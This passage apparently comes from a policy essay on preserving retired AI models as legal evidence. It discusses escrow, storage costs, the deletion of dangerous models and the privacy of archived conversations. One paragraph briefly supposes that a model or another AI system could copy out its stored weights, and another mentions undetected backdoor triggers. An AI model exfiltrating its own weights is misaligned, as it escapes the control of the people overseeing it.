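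If no auditor checked the archived model in time, hospitals' saved conversations can help show that it is the model they used. Suppose five hospitals still have questions and answers from 2029, and the archived model reproduces hundreds of those answers word for word. That would be unlikely if the provider had archived a different model. A poor match would prove less, because the hospitals may not have saved the hidden instructions or sampling settings needed to reproduce the answers.

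### Who should hold the archive

A provider can keep the archive in-house or place a copy with an escrow company, which releases the files only in agreed circumstances, such as an insolvency or a court order. Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a supplier fails. A state body could also hold models in a public archive, much as a national library holds books.

| | Provider keeps it | Escrow company | Public archive |
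|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of theft | No new copy outside the company | One more copy to protect | One target with many companies' models |
| Access for a claimant | Usually needs a court order | Depends on the contract | Depends on the law, probably through approved experts |
| Cost | Storage and staff | Storage, staff and a yearly fee | Taxes or a charge on providers |
| If the provider becomes insolvent | A liquidator may sell or delete it | Can survive if the fees are paid and the contract holds | Survives if the state keeps funding it |

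Proofs of retention make self-custody more credible without creating another copy for thieves to target. But they don't protect the files after an insolvency. The quarterly proofs would stop, and the auditor would learn of the loss too late to prevent it.

For the medical advice system, the provider should probably keep two copies and place an encrypted third copy in escrow, with the fees paid in advance until 2053. The escrow company should not have the decryption key. The provider could, for example, split the key among five trustees so that any three could open the archive. A thief would then need the file and three trustees' parts of the key, and the trustees could still open the archive if the provider went bankrupt. The contract would also have to prevent a liquidator from demanding the copy back.

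Open-weight models are much simpler to archive because theft of the weights is not a concern. A public repository can hold the weights at little cost, but a company running a service with them would still have to store its own instructions, filters and logs.

### What thirty years of storage costs

One advocate of preserving retired models has estimated that storing a multi-terabyte model for thirty years costs about $10,000. This can easily be checked from the model's size and the price of storage. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, so three copies take up 6. Amazon's US list prices for cloud storage have been roughly those in the table for years.

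| Type of storage | Price per terabyte per month | Three copies for thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Archive that takes hours to retrieve | $1 | $2,160 |
| Archive with immediate retrieval | $4 | $8,640 |
| Standard storage | $23 | $49,680 |

The estimate is therefore about right for an archive that an auditor can check immediately. These figures exclude retrieval charges, escrow fees and any change in prices.

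Running the model costs more than storing it. Just loading 2 terabytes of weights takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and 32 would be more practical. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, an eight-hour restoration on 32 chips costs $768, or about $23,000 if the officer does it every year for thirty years. Staff and auditors would add to the cost.

Keeping the training data as well as its manifest would also cost more. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, and storing three copies in the slowest archive for thirty years would cost about $65,000. All of these sums are small for a company that can afford to train a model of this size. A clinic with a small distilled model would pay far less for storage but might struggle to find someone to do the work.

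### Models that may be too dangerous to keep

The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, objects to Anthropic's promise to keep its models. He accepts that the case for preservation is considerable and includes its value to researchers. But he imagines a company discovering, some time after a release, that its model is extremely capable at something like designing biological weapons. Somebody could steal the stored weights, or the model or another AI system could copy them out. He thinks the company should then delete the weights, and that this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

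A reader replied that the company could move such a model to a high-security site with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and set a date for permanent deletion. This would make theft over the internet very difficult, though an employee could still carry a disk out. Proofs of retention would still work, since staff could bring the auditor's challenge in and take the short answer out.

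The deletion date is harder to reconcile with late claims. If the model were deleted after five years, it would be gone before either patient in the invented case knew what had happened. A company that had to delete a dangerous model could first let an independent expert test it on any suspected harms and save the raw answers. The company could also keep the rest of the archive, including the fingerprint and the training-data manifest. These records would be much less useful than a working model, because nobody could ask the deleted model a new question.

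Häggström's argument justifies deleting a few models, but not routine deletion. A court or regulator should approve each deletion, because a provider that suspected a fault in its model's dosing advice could otherwise call the model dangerous and destroy the evidence. Deletion would achieve little for open-weight models.

### Private conversations in the archive

A patient who asked an AI model about a drug in 2029 may not want a company to keep the conversation until 2053, and data-protection law may not allow it. A large store of health information would also attract thieves.

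The provider does not need to keep every conversation. It could keep monthly totals, such as how many kidney patients received each dose, and use invented patients for its reference questions. A small sample of real conversations, stored without names and encrypted with a separate key, would show whether the invented cases were realistic. Even without names, a rare illness and a date can identify someone.

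For an individual claim, the clinic can keep the text in the patient's file while the provider keeps only a hash. The provider should add a random number to the text before hashing it and give that number to the clinic. Without the random number, someone who had the hash could work out a short conversation by guessing its text and testing each guess. If the clinic's copy matches the hash in 2041, neither side has altered it. The hash may still count as personal data in the EU, so this reduces the privacy problem but doesn't remove it.

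These measures protect most patients, but monthly totals would not reveal a backdoor trigger. A longer retention period for conversations that led to a complaint or an unusual dose would preserve some of the most useful records.

### Common failures

Some of these faults appear at the next restoration, while others can go unnoticed until somebody needs the archive in court.

| Failure | How it shows |
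|---|---|
| The provider registered the wrong model | The archived model's answers do not match those saved from the live service |
| The tokenizer or conversation template is missing or from another version | The restored model produces garbled or badly arranged text |
| The template inserts today's date | Answers change from one day to the next |
| A system prompt or filter is missing | The restored model answers questions that the service refused, or leaves out its usual warnings |
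| The officer moved the model to new chips or software | Answers begin the same way as the originals and then diverge |
| Nobody recorded the batch sizes | An answer changes when the model processes other requests alongside it |
| The software adds numbers in a random order | Repeated runs differ even on the same machine with the same settings |
| A few blocks are missing | Quarterly proofs usually succeed, but the hash of the whole file is wrong |
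| Nobody can find the decryption key | Every proof succeeds, but the model will not load |
| The provider has the auditor's secret key | Nothing looks wrong, because the provider can forge the proofs |
| The auditor is not independent | The same people control the provider's and the auditor's signing keys |
| The officer registered the files late | The first timestamp is later than the release, or even the first complaint |
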